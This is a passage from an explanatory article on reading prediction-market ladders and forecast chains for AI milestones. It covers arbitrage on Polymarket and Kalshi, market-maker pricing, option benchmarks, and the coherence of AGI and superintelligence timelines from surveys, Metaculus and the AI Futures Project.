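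A trader may also be unable to trade at the displayed prices. If the 32-hour contract last traded at 65 cents but the best current buyer offers 62, NO costs 38 cents and the pair costs 98. She also has to place two orders, and the price of the second can move before she completes it.

Still, the pair includes a free bet, because it pays two dollars if the horizon ends between 16 and 32 hours. The METR staff polled in late 2025 put the chance of that at about 39%. Someone who agreed with them would expect the pair to pay $1.39, and would buy it even at $1.25, its price if the rungs were in the right order and 25 points apart. An inversion between 16 and 32 hours would therefore attract ordinary bettors as well as arbitrageurs.

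The free bet on a result between 21 and 22 hours is worth very little, because the normal curve fitted to the same poll gives that bracket a probability of about 3%. With two cents of fees and a year to wait, an inversion of nearly 4 cents wouldn't compensate even a trader who trusted the curve. Small inversions can therefore persist on long-dated AI ladders, mainly between closely spaced rungs.

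### What traders charge for waiting

The 5% in the example is realistic. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, estimated the return that Polymarket's traders require for locking up money until a contract settles. They treat a price as

price = probability × D(τ)

where D(τ) is the value today of a dollar that arrives after a delay of τ. To separate the delay from doubt about the outcome, they looked for contracts that were nearly certain. One side had to stay at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, with no large reversal afterwards. At each distance from settlement they took the highest prices, where doubt should be smallest. The average return these prices implied was between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how they defined the highest prices. Any remaining doubt would make these estimates too high.

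One example is a Polymarket question on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, NO cost about 96 cents, which gave a buyer about 4.2% for waiting until the question resolved. YES therefore cost about 4 cents, although hardly anyone can have thought the chance was 4%. The top rungs of a year-long AI ladder can be overpriced for the same reason, so a price of 4 cents on "above 256 hours" may mostly reflect interest rather than probability.

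An exchange can reduce this effect by paying interest on traders' collateral, as Kalshi does. Polymarket introduced 4% rewards on selected long-running questions. If the trader in the example earned 4% on her 95 cents, she would give up only 1% by waiting and would keep about 4 of her 5 cents before fees. Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain contracts traded closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket. The two exchanges also differ in users, fees and questions, so the comparison only suggests that interest is the reason.

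### How exchanges link prices

The simplest arrangement is to give every rung its own order book, a list of offers to buy and sell, and leave consistency to arbitrageurs. Stock options work this way. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (Dudík, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of options on the S&P 500 share index that expired in December 2021, which had 56 thresholds. Traders could combine these to bet on about 1,500 ranges. Each threshold traded separately, so anyone who wanted to remove every inconsistency had to go through all of them.

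Kalshi keeps separate books but returns some of the money early. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) reports that, for eligible sets of mutually exclusive or "directional" contracts, Kalshi releases collateral when a trader's positions guarantee part of the payout. The pair in the example always pays at least a dollar, so if it qualified, the trader would get that dollar back at once and the year's interest would no longer matter. But early release can restrict her from selling the positions later.

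Polymarket groups mutually exclusive outcomes and lets traders convert some positions into others. Take a question with three brackets: up to 16 hours, 16 to 32, and above 32. NO on the lower two brackets pays two dollars if the horizon ends above 32 hours and one dollar otherwise. That is the same as one dollar in cash plus YES on the top bracket, and a program called the NegRisk Adapter makes this exchange immediately. In general, for any m of the outcomes,

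NO on each of the m outcomes = (m − 1) dollars + YES on every other outcome

Suppose the three YES prices are 40, 35 and 30 cents, which add up to $1.05. The three NO contracts then cost 60, 65 and 70 cents, or $1.95 in total. The adapter converts them into $2, so the trader earns 5 cents without waiting for the markets to resolve.

The adapter doesn't work in the other direction. If the YES prices add up to only 95 cents, a trader can buy all three and be sure of a dollar, but only when the question settles. Over a year, this earns the same quarter of a cent as the pair of rungs. On Polymarket, traders should therefore correct bracket prices faster when they add up to more than 100% than when they add up to less. The adapter also doesn't work for separate "above 16" and "above 32" questions, because both can resolve as YES.

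Conversion also reduces the cost of waiting, because the trader gets most of the money back early. Suppose a nearly certain NO that settles in a year costs 96 cents as a separate question. If seven of eight linked brackets have become almost impossible, the adapter spreads the 4-cent discount over the seven NO contracts, so each should cost about 99.4 cents. Gebele and Matthes found this pattern on Polymarket, where prices were closest to a dollar in the groups with the most outcomes. A ladder of linked brackets should therefore exaggerate unlikely outcomes less than a ladder of separate rungs.

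The most thorough solution is to price all the brackets from one formula. An automated market maker is a program that always offers to trade, at prices it calculates from what it has sold so far. The economist Robin Hanson's *logarithmic market scoring rule* is the best-known formula. If the program has sold θᵢ contracts on bracket i, the total that traders have paid depends on the cost function

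C = b × ln( Σ exp(θᵢ/b) )

and the price of bracket i is

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ/b) / Σ exp(θⱼ/b)

The prices always add up to one. A trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. A smaller b makes prices move faster.

With three brackets, b = 100 and no sales yet, every bracket costs 33.3 cents. Buying 50 contracts on "above 32 hours" costs $19.58, raises that bracket to 45.2 cents and lowers the other two to 27.4 cents each. The program prices "above 16 hours" by adding the top two brackets, which gives 72.6 cents. A higher rung can never cost more than a lower one, because the lower rung includes every bracket in the higher one.

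The program that keeps these prices consistent can lose up to b × ln N with N brackets, which is $110 here and $208 with eight brackets. Somebody has to cover that loss. A larger b lets people trade more without moving prices much, but it also increases the possible loss.

Dudík and colleagues mention a real market of this kind, where traders at Carnegie Mellon University forecast the opening day of a new computer science building. It had 365 outcomes, one for each day of a year, and traders could bet on any range of dates. With much narrower brackets, the usual method becomes slow because the program has to add up every bracket. The market maker's maximum loss also grows without limit as the brackets narrow.

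One proposed remedy calculates Hanson's prices exactly but stores partial sums in a tree, so calculating a price needs only the sums along one path. For an index value recorded to the cent, with 524,288 possible outcomes, this takes about 19 steps. A second remedy runs several of Hanson's markets side by side, from coarse brackets to fine ones, and automatically removes inconsistencies between them.

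In their illustration of the second remedy, one market splits a range into halves and another splits it into quarters. After a trader buys the lowest quarter, the two lower quarters together cost 60 cents, while the lower half still costs 50 cents in the other market. The program buys the half at 50, sells the two quarters at 60 and continues until the prices agree, at about 55 cents with their settings. The trader receives the gain as a lower price. With suitable settings, the program's maximum loss does not grow as the brackets get narrower. They tested the design with simulated traders, so it needs a trial with real ones.

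### How much arbitrage traders have found

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for arbitrage in Polymarket questions that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped each account's trades into windows of about an hour. If an account had bought or sold a set of positions worth a guaranteed dollar for a different total price, they counted the difference as profit. They estimated that these profits totaled $39.6 million for the year. The ten most successful accounts made about a fifth of that, and the top one made $2 million in 4,049 transactions. Polymarket charged no fee per trade at the time, which helped these traders.

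Gebele and colleagues studied 32,702 groups of linked Polymarket questions and 259 million trades, through the end of 2025, and found only $1.12 million. The gap comes from what each team counted, not from the difference in coverage, since their period was longer and they found just $291,424 when they restricted their method to the same year.

| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
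|---|---|---|
| YES and NO on one question | $10.6 million | excluded |
| All outcomes of one event | $29.0 million | $1.12 million |
| Questions in different groups | about $0.1 million | excluded |
| Time allowed to assemble a set | about an hour | about 10 seconds before a conversion, or 10 minutes for a complete set |
| Missing unlikely outcomes | allowed, with an estimated cost | not allowed |

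The first row is doubtful. Polymarket shows YES and NO as two views of one order book, so a real gap between them should be very rare. Gebele and colleagues compared the two views over a week of 308 million messages and found 20 mismatches, which they attribute to faults in the data feed. An hour is also long enough for prices to move. Someone who buys YES, then buys NO forty minutes later after the price of YES has risen, has made a successful bet on the price rather than an arbitrage.

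A trader who leaves out the unlikely outcomes also takes a risk, because one of them may happen. For these reasons, the larger total is best read as an upper estimate. The smaller total misses anyone who assembled positions slowly. It also includes estimated values for positions that traders still held, and only $206,000 of it came from the cleanest trade, converting a complete set of NO contracts directly into cash. Gebele and colleagues left out 75 conversions, worth $382,000, that three accounts made within seven minutes, because the pattern looked more like coordinated transfers than ordinary arbitrage.

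The order books reflect the asymmetry of Polymarket's adapter. In sampled hours from 14 April to 19 May 2026, the same team found 2,098 episodes in which YES positions were too cheap, the direction the adapter can't convert, and 36 in which NO positions were too cheap. About 97% of the profit came through the adapter and only $32,000 from complete sets held to settlement. Some mispricings vanish in seconds, but 366 of the 624 episodes whose durations the team analyzed lasted at least 50 minutes.

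Before late 2022, Polymarket used automated market makers with a separate pool of money for each question. Mispricings in both directions were about equally common, and some lasted more than a day. A market maker keeps a ladder consistent only if one formula sets prices for the whole ladder.

None of this work measures inverted rungs directly. Gebele and colleagues studied only mutually exclusive outcomes. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model, followed by manual checks, to find related questions in different groups, but they required outcomes that always resolve alike. This excludes ladder rungs, because one rung implies another without being equivalent to it. Neither team checked whether AI ladders on Kalshi or Polymarket stay in order, and this remains unmeasured. The AI ladder with known prices is on Manifold, which uses play money. In February 2026 its rungs were in order, even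 where their thresholds were an hour apart.

### Bitcoin thresholds and option prices

The prices on a ladder can be correctly ordered and still all be too high. For Bitcoin, prediction market prices can be checked against options on its price. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (Portnaya, 2026) compared three Polymarket contracts from 2023 with options on the exchange Binance that had the same threshold and date. The contracts were on whether Bitcoin would end August above $26,000 and above $28,000, and whether it would end September above $27,000.

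An option to buy Bitcoin at a fixed price is worth more if its price is likely to move a lot. Portnaya used the standard Black–Scholes model to find the volatility σ that each option's price implied, and then calculated what a one-dollar threshold contract should cost:

price = exp(−rτ) × Φ(d₂), with d₂ = [ln(S/K) + (r − σ²/2)τ] / (σ√τ)

Here S is Bitcoin's current price, K the threshold, τ the time left in years, r the interest rate and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. In this model, the logarithm of the future price is normally distributed, just as the logarithm of METR's time horizon is when a forecast puts a normal curve over its doublings.

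Across 287 hourly comparisons, Polymarket's prices were on average 6.3 points higher than those implied by options, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 9.4 points. For the September contract, Polymarket's price averaged 40.4 cents and the options-implied price averaged 34.8 cents. Gaps usually halved in about four hours. Waiting for the payout can explain very little of the difference, since a month's delay at 5% a year is worth only 0.4 cents.

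The gap was largest at low probabilities and long before the deadline. When the option-implied probability was 10 points lower, the gap was about 4 points larger. Portnaya thinks speculators overpay for unlikely outcomes, as bettors do for outsiders in horse races. That would again make the top rungs of a ladder the least reliable. But part of the relationship may come from measurement error, because an option quote that is too low by chance both lowers the estimated probability and widens the gap.

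Three contracts is also a very small sample, and hourly prices of one contract are far from independent. On the $26,000 contract, Polymarket's price was below the benchmark more often than above it. A simulated strategy that traded against the gap made money after costs, but over only 16 trades, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. A benchmark built from options on another exchange, Deribit, gave an average gap of 11 points on the same contracts, so the benchmark is uncertain by several points. Four contracts on Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, had an average gap of 1.3 points, though the true gap could be zero. Nobody trades options on METR's time horizon, so an AI ladder has no such benchmark.

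### The same rung on two platforms

Two exchanges can list what looks like the same question at different prices. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, collected 102,275 events from ten platforms up to August 2025. They used language models to find questions that had the same meaning or where one implied the other, and checked samples by hand. About 6% of events were linked in one of these ways to an event on another platform. Even among the most heavily traded pairs, prices typically remained inconsistent by 2% to 4% after trading costs.

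Prices on two exchanges can differ without either being wrong, because similar contracts sometimes settle on different data. Kalshi settles its contracts on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket has used LaGuardia Airport. The two places often record different temperatures, so a rung at 80 degrees can pay out on one exchange and not on the other.

Polymarket's question on the 2024 US presidential election settled once the major news networks had called the result, while Kalshi's settled on who was inaugurated in January. Before election night, the prices for Donald Trump differed by about 3 cents on average and at times by 7. Gebele and Matthes treat Kalshi's question as narrower, because a candidate could be called the winner and still not take office. A trader could therefore buy YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi, just as she would buy YES on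 a lower rung and NO on a higher one.

The guarantee isn't quite complete, because a candidate could lose the networks' call and still be inaugurated, and then both contracts would pay nothing. The trader would also have to wait until January for Kalshi's contract to settle, although Polymarket's would settle in November. No exchange can cancel a position on one platform against a position on another, so she needs the full price of both and can't get any of it back early.

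They also simulated a strategy that always bought the matched pair with the highest annualised return and held it to settlement. It gained about 1,200% over 15 trades in 800 days. That figure may be unreliable, because choosing the widest gaps also tends to select pairs whose rules differ in ways the matching missed.

Two platforms can write rules for an AI rung that diverge in the same way. Suppose one settles "above 32 hours" on the first figure METR publishes for a model and another uses METR's figure at the end of the year. If METR first reports 34 hours and a later correction lowers that by 10%, to 30.6, the rung pays out on the first platform only. Apart from fees, interest and thin trading, the fair gap between the two prices is

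P(only the first pays) − P(only the second pays)

If traders think there is a 6% chance that a correction takes the figure back below 32 hours, and a 1% chance that one raises it above, the first contract should cost 5 cents more than the second. Buying YES on the cheaper contract and NO on the more expensive one would then be a fair bet on whether METR revises its number, even though it would look like an arbitrage with a 5-cent profit.

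## Ladders of dates and chains of milestones

A date ladder is a set of questions about the same event with different deadlines, for example whether AI will reach some milestone by the end of 2028, by 2030 and by 2035. Many of the best-known AI forecasts belong to a ladder like this.

### Reading a date ladder

Let T be the date on which the event happens. A rung gives the probability that T is no later than its date t, which is the cumulative distribution of the arrival time:

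F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

Subtracting neighbouring rungs gives the probability of arrival between their dates, just as it gives the brackets of a threshold ladder. People often want to know something slightly different, namely the chance of arrival in the next few years if the event hasn't happened yet. For a period from a to b, that is

P(a < T ≤ b | T > a) = (F(b) − F(a)) / (1 − F(a))

In the eighth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel survey, in April and May 2026, the median expert's quartiles for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were 2039, 2050 and 2065. These dates were conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which had a forecast probability of 80%. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives the date ladder of a single forecaster who holds exactly these views: 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

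| Date | Chance by then, if before 2100 | Chance by then | Chance since the previous row, if not yet | The same, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 25% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 33% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 2.0% |

The institute's heading describes this result as a median forecast of AGI by 2050. For the forecaster in the table, though, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50/80), halfway between the quartiles at 2050 and 2065, so this forecaster's unconditional median is about 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so the same correction would move their date later too.

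The last column shows that after 2039 the chance stays between 2% and 3% a year for the rest of the century, so this forecaster doesn't expect anything special in 2050.

The expert who gave the panel's median date may not be the one who gave its median probability. Still, dropping the condition can only move a coherent expert's median date later, so the panel's median can't move earlier than 2050. How far it moves depends on whether the experts who doubt that AGI will arrive this century also give late dates for it.

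The formula also shows how a forecast should change as time passes and the event has not happened. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus's median date for the first "weakly general" AI system was 3 September 2027, with a range from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. If that range covers the middle half of the forecast, as it normally does on Metaculus, a quarter of the probability was on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed.

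The 25% probability on past dates may be reasonable, because a system that companies have already announced could later turn out to pass the tests. It may also come from forecasters who haven't updated their forecasts for months. If the answer can't be a past date, the remaining 75% has to be scaled up to 100%. The median would then move thirteen months later, to the old 62.5% quantile around October 2028, without any news about AI.

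### One grid for thresholds and dates

Some metrics are records, such as the best time horizon that METR has measured so far. For a record that never falls, date ladders and threshold ladders describe the same events. Let M(t) be the record at date t, and T(x) the first date on which it reaches x. The record has reached 8 hours by the end of 2027 exactly when its value at the end of 2027 is at least 8 hours, so

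P(T(x) ≤ t) = P(M(t) ≥ x)

(Threshold ladders usually ask whether the metric ends *above* x, but the difference matters only if the record lands exactly on a threshold.)

Suppose a forecaster's median for the best 80% horizon is 4 hours at the end of 2026, 16 hours at the end of 2027 and 64 hours at the end of 2028. She puts a bell curve, measured in doublings, around each median, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 respectively.

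| The record reaches | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2% | 84% | 98% |
| 16 hours | 0% | 50% | 91% |
| 32 hours | 0% | 16% | 75% |

Each column is a threshold ladder and each row is a date ladder. The probabilities can't rise down a column or fall along a row. If the same forecaster gave 2029 as her median date for 8 hours in another survey, she would be giving at most 50% to an event that she puts at 98% in the table.

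Coherence requires only these two rules. One can show this by picking a percentile at random and setting the record at every date to that percentile of the distribution in that date's column. If the rows never fall, no percentile falls from one column to the next, so the result is a possible history of the record. Drawing many such histories reproduces every number in the grid.

A forecaster's median value for a date also implies her median date for that value, and vice versa. If her median record at the end of 2026 is 4 hours, her median date for reaching 4 hours is the end of 2026. A survey that asks for a median value at one date and a median date for another value therefore gives two points on one curve, which are enough to calculate the growth rate between them.

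The identity fails if the record can fall, as it does when METR corrects a figure downwards. A question on whether METR will report 8 hours by the end of the year is then at least as likely to resolve as yes as a question on whether the record will be at least 8 hours at the end of the year. The two questions also need the same rule for dating a result. METR often measures a model weeks after its release, so the same record can count for 2026 if a question uses release dates and for 2027 if it uses publication dates.

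### Eight-hour tasks by 2030

The institute's panel answered both kinds of question about METR's 80% horizon. Experts' median for the best horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and their median date for 80% success on 8-hour tasks was 2030. Getting from 3.4 to 8 hours takes

log₂(8 / 3.4) = 1.23 doublings

The end of 2026 is three years before the start of 2030 and four years before the end of 2030, so the two medians imply a doubling every 2.4 to 3.2 years. The table shows the same calculation for each group in the panel, along with the doubling time implied for 2026 itself, when the record on 20 April was 1.5 hours.

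| Group | Best 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Date for 8 hours | Implied doubling time, April to December 2026 | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7.1 months | 2.4 to 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 6.9 months | 10 to 20 months |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8.4 months | 7.1 to 7.8 years |

Measured doublings have been much faster than this. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, staff member Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated 4.5. At 4 months per doubling, the record would go from 3.4 to 8 hours in about five months, by the end of May 2027.

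Taken together, the experts' medians imply growth at a little over half the measured speed until the end of December, then a sudden drop to between a quarter and a fifth of that. Experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but hardly any can have a reason to expect it to begin at New Year. More likely, they extended the recent trend for the near question and relied on a general impression for the distant one. The superforecasters' answers have a much smaller break at the same point.

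### What the panel's medians can bear

Combining two medians from a panel is legitimate up to a point. Each expert's median record over time forms a curve, and the panel's median at each date forms another. The panel's curve reaches 8 hours when half of the experts' curves have, which is also the panel's median date for 8 hours. So if all the experts answered both questions coherently, the two published figures lie on the panel's curve. But that curve may not match any expert's own, and its growth rate may not be typical of the panel.

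The 8-hour question alone supports a firmer conclusion. At least half the experts gave 2030 or later. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings, and the start of 2030 was 3.7 years away, so each of these experts' median forecasts implied an average doubling time of 18 months or more, over four times the measured doubling time.

However, a late median date doesn't always mean that someone expects slow growth. Suppose an expert gives a 45% chance that the fast trend continues, with 8 hours reached in 2027, and a 55% chance that progress stalls for years. Her median date falls in the second scenario and could easily be 2030 or later, even though she thinks 8 hours in 2027 is quite likely. Her 25% quantile would show this, because it falls in 2027.

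The wording may have pushed the dates back too. The institute describes the question as asking when a model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert 8 hours *or more*. Taken literally, that includes tasks of several weeks, so it is harder than an 80% horizon of exactly 8 hours. Respondents may also have doubted that METR could measure such a result at all. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues write that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Superforecasters answered the same question, though, and gave a date two years earlier, so the wording can't fully explain the experts' later date. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) include economists as well as computer scientists and technologists, and some of them may rarely look at METR's results.

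The measured trend also has problems. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on the February figure for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the recent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. Noise affects records especially, because a record is the highest of many measurements. A lucky result raises it and later ordinary results can't lower it, so a record tends to reach each threshold somewhat earlier than the underlying ability does. Even so, noise would have to distort the measurements a great deal to make a doubling time of 18 months look like four months.

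### A record in the middle of the survey

METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed, when most respondents had probably already answered. For anyone who answered after that, the identity implies that the record can't end the year below 3.1 hours and that the date for reaching 3.1 hours is known.

An expert who kept the growth rates in the table but restarted from the new record would forecast 6.6 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours between August and November 2027, more than two years earlier than she first forecast. The date moves this far because she forecast very slow growth after 2026. If a doubling takes three years, a record one doubling higher than expected brings the date forward by about three years.

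She could also decide that Mythos Preview had merely arrived early and leave her year-end forecast at 3.4 hours. But she would then be expecting the record to rise by only a tenth in nearly eight months. At the measured pace, that rise takes about sixteen days, and the record had just doubled in less than three weeks.

### Milestones that must come in order

If milestone B presupposes milestone A, the rule that an event can't be more probable than one it requires applies at every date t:

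P(B by t) ≤ P(A by t)

If milestone B depends on milestone A, B can't be more likely than A by any date. This is stricter than requiring the medians to be in the right order. For example, if a forecaster gives A a 50% chance by 2028 and 60% by 2035, and B a 50% chance by 2030 and 75% by 2035, the medians are in the right order, but the forecast is incoherent because B is more likely than A by 2035. The AI Impacts dates for "every task" and "every occupation" violated the rule even at the medians.

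The rule holds only if B presupposes A, and a harder milestone doesn't always include an easier one. The Forecasting Research Institute described AGI in two ways in the same post. The survey's strict definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and limits the cost. A footnote describes a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

Reaching the footnote's milestone doesn't imply reaching the survey's, even though the footnote's sounds harder. A system could beat the best humans at nearly everything and still fail in one occupation or cost too much, so a forecaster could put the footnote's date first without contradiction.

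When B does presuppose A, its probability is a product:

P(B by t) = P(A by t) × P(B by t | A by t)

The last factor has to be a conditional probability. If B requires A, a forecaster who gives A 70% by 2030 and B 50% by 2030 shouldn't multiply them to get 35% for both, because the 50% already accounts for the chance that A doesn't happen. The probability of B by 2030, given that A happens by then, is 50/70, or about 71%.

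### Why the gaps don't add up

Forecasters often describe a chain by its gaps, for example two years from A to B and another two from B to C. If these are medians, the median time from A to C isn't necessarily four years.

Suppose a chain has two gaps, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years, so each has a median of 2 years. If the gaps are independent, there are nine equally likely totals: 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years. The median total is 7 years, although the two medians add up to 4. One slow gap is enough to delay the end of the chain, and the chance that at least one gap is slow is higher than the chance for either gap alone.

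The result changes if the gaps are correlated. If the two gaps are always both short, both medium or both long, the possible totals are 2, 4 and 12 years, and the median total is 4, the sum of the two medians. In this extreme case the other quantiles add up too. Averages add up whatever the correlation, so with an average gap of 3 years, the average total is 6 in both versions.

Adding the median gaps between milestones tends to put the end of a chain too early when long delays are possible and the gaps are at least partly independent. The medians of independent gaps do add when the distributions are symmetric, like the bell curve, but gaps between AI milestones rarely have symmetric distributions because they can't be shorter than zero but can last for decades.

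### From weak AGI to superintelligence on Metaculus

On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed these forecasts for three linked questions. The range again appears to be the middle half of the forecast.

| Question | Median | Range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the first weakly general AI system | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | about 1,800 |
| Date of the first general AI system | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 |
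| Months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI | 28.1 | 8.45 to 117 | 357 |

The general system has to pass a harder list of tests than the weak one, and each quartile of its forecast arrival date is later, as a chain requires. The forecasts give a 50% chance that a general system arrives by 8 November 2030 and at least a 75% chance that a weak one does. If a weak system has arrived by then, the chance that a general one has too is between 50% and 67%, assuming every general system would also pass the weaker tests.

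The 38 months between the two median dates are not a forecast of the gap between the systems. Metaculus asks about a gap directly only in the third question, where the median is 28 months from weak AGI to superintelligence. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in early January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general system, which looks like a contradiction.

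This may only be an effect of adding medians. Fitting a lognormal (a skewed curve) to each set of three published numbers gives an estimate of the total. If the date of weak AGI and the gap after it are independent, the median date for superintelligence is near the end of 2031, two years later than the simple sum and a year after the date for the general system. If they are perfectly correlated, so that early weak AGI always means a short gap, the median is the simple sum, January 2030.

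The answers are therefore inconsistent only if forecasters think the date and the gap are strongly linked, which nobody has asked them. Even then, the inconsistency might arise because different people answered the questions, since the gap question has a fifth as many forecasters as the others. A question on the date of superintelligence would be easier to check against the rest of the chain.

Metaculus also has questions that tie one event to the date of another. Forecasters gave a 0.5% chance that mind uploading (copying a human mind to a computer) will happen before AGI, and a 4.5% chance that it will have happened by five years after AGI. The second figure includes the first, which leaves a 4% chance that uploading comes in the five years after AGI. Questions of this form can show what people expect AGI to bring, even if they disagree about its date by decades.

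### The AI Futures Project's chain

The AI Futures Project forecasts a more detailed chain, which runs from automated programming to superintelligence.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely only on automated AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
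| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The definition of the Automated Coder compares engineers working without AI to AI working without engineers. A company could reach this milestone and still keep its engineers, because people and AI together might do better than either alone.

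The last two milestones must come in order, since anything much better than the best humans is also at least as good as them. The other milestones are very likely to come in order, but this isn't logically guaranteed. The definitions of the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher depend on what a company would choose, so cost matters, while TED-AI is defined by ability. A TED-AI that was extremely expensive to run could therefore exist before any company preferred automated researchers to human ones.

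The Automated Coder is also connected to the threshold ladders on METR's horizon. In the April 2026 version of the forecast, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year of work, down from his earlier estimate of three years. If a working year is 2,000 hours, the record of 1.5 hours was 10.4 doublings short. At the measured pace of four months per doubling, the record would reach one year in the autumn of 2029. His median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028, which requires an average doubling time of about two and a half months, so his forecast roughly depends on growth speeding up. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or six months at the measured pace.

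### Gaps that move together

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the whole chain with one model, which simulates many possible histories of AI development, each with its own date for every milestone. The probabilities come from counting histories, so they are coherent if the milestones are in order within each history.

This approach also allows for correlated gaps. One of the model's inputs is how quickly AI improves at *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland wrote that he set this input to 2.1 and Kokotajlo set it to 3.0. Changing only that number in Kokotajlo's version increased the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. The input matters most after the Superhuman AI Researcher, when AI does all the research, so a history in which research taste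 improves slowly has long gaps at each of the later steps. Adding median gaps is therefore less misleading for this part of the chain than it would be if the gaps were independent.

The most recent forecasts are for milestones in the middle of the chain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, months or years earlier than they had thought before. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

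Together these forecasts imply that the gap between the two milestones could be very short. Suppose TED-AI requires the Superhuman AI Researcher, and an author gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and the Superhuman AI Researcher a 75% chance. If the Superhuman AI Researcher does arrive before 2028, the chance that TED-AI also arrives by then is 50/75, or 67%. For any author, this conditional chance is at least as high as the chance they give TED-AI itself, because it is that chance divided by a number no greater than one. An author at the top of the range therefore gives at least a 65% chance that the second milestone will follow the first within months.

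All these forecasts assume no large deliberate slowdown in AI development, so readers who think one is possible have to adjust them. Someone who accepts a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, would estimate the overall chance at 35%. The institute's panel made no such assumption, so its AGI dates aren't directly comparable with these forecasts, even where the definitions are similar.

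Lifland and colleagues reached their dates in several ways. In the most elaborate, they kept only the simulated histories that matched their estimate, based on a METR report, that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those histories, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the two estimates together implied slower growth between May and November than most of the selected histories had.

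This kind of filtering updates every milestone in the chain at once and keeps them consistent, but any error in the estimate passes into all the dates. The 1.7 is uncertain, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues' simpler extrapolations mostly put the milestone between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

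One of their methods works backwards along the chain. A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps speeding up its own development without needing more computing hardware. Superintelligence would come after the Superhuman AI Researcher, so they infer that the latter would arrive in 2027. The inference is sound, but only if the singularity happens. If someone gives that a 40% chance, the argument supports a 40% probability of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and a higher probability would need other evidence.

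## Asking the same question again each year or each survey wave

The AI Futures Project revises its dates for the same milestones every few months. Other organisations ask the same panel a question again, or ask new people the same question each year. What a reader can learn from comparing two answers depends on whether the milestone's definition has changed and whether the same people answered.

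Answers in a fixed-event series are directly comparable because they all concern the same event, but nobody can score them until then. A rolling series produces an outcome to score every year, but each edition is about a different outcome. If a crowd forecasts a benchmark score of 40% for the end of one year and 80% for the end of the next, it may have expected that rise all along. The crowd's errors are still comparable across editions, because it makes each forecast about a year ahead.

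| | Same people each time | New sample each time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed event | How those people's forecasts changed | How the field's forecasts changed, mixed with changes in who answered |
| Rolling | Whether particular forecasters stay accurate | Whether this kind of crowd stays accurate |

### The same panel, nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute built its panel to follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that it includes 339 experts. The first question the institute repeated was about AI's effect on society by 2040. It uses the ten-level Technological Richter Scale, which the writer and statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10 (the epoch). Each panelist divides 100% probability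 among the levels, which gives an expected level.

| Mean expected level | June to August 2025 | April to May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
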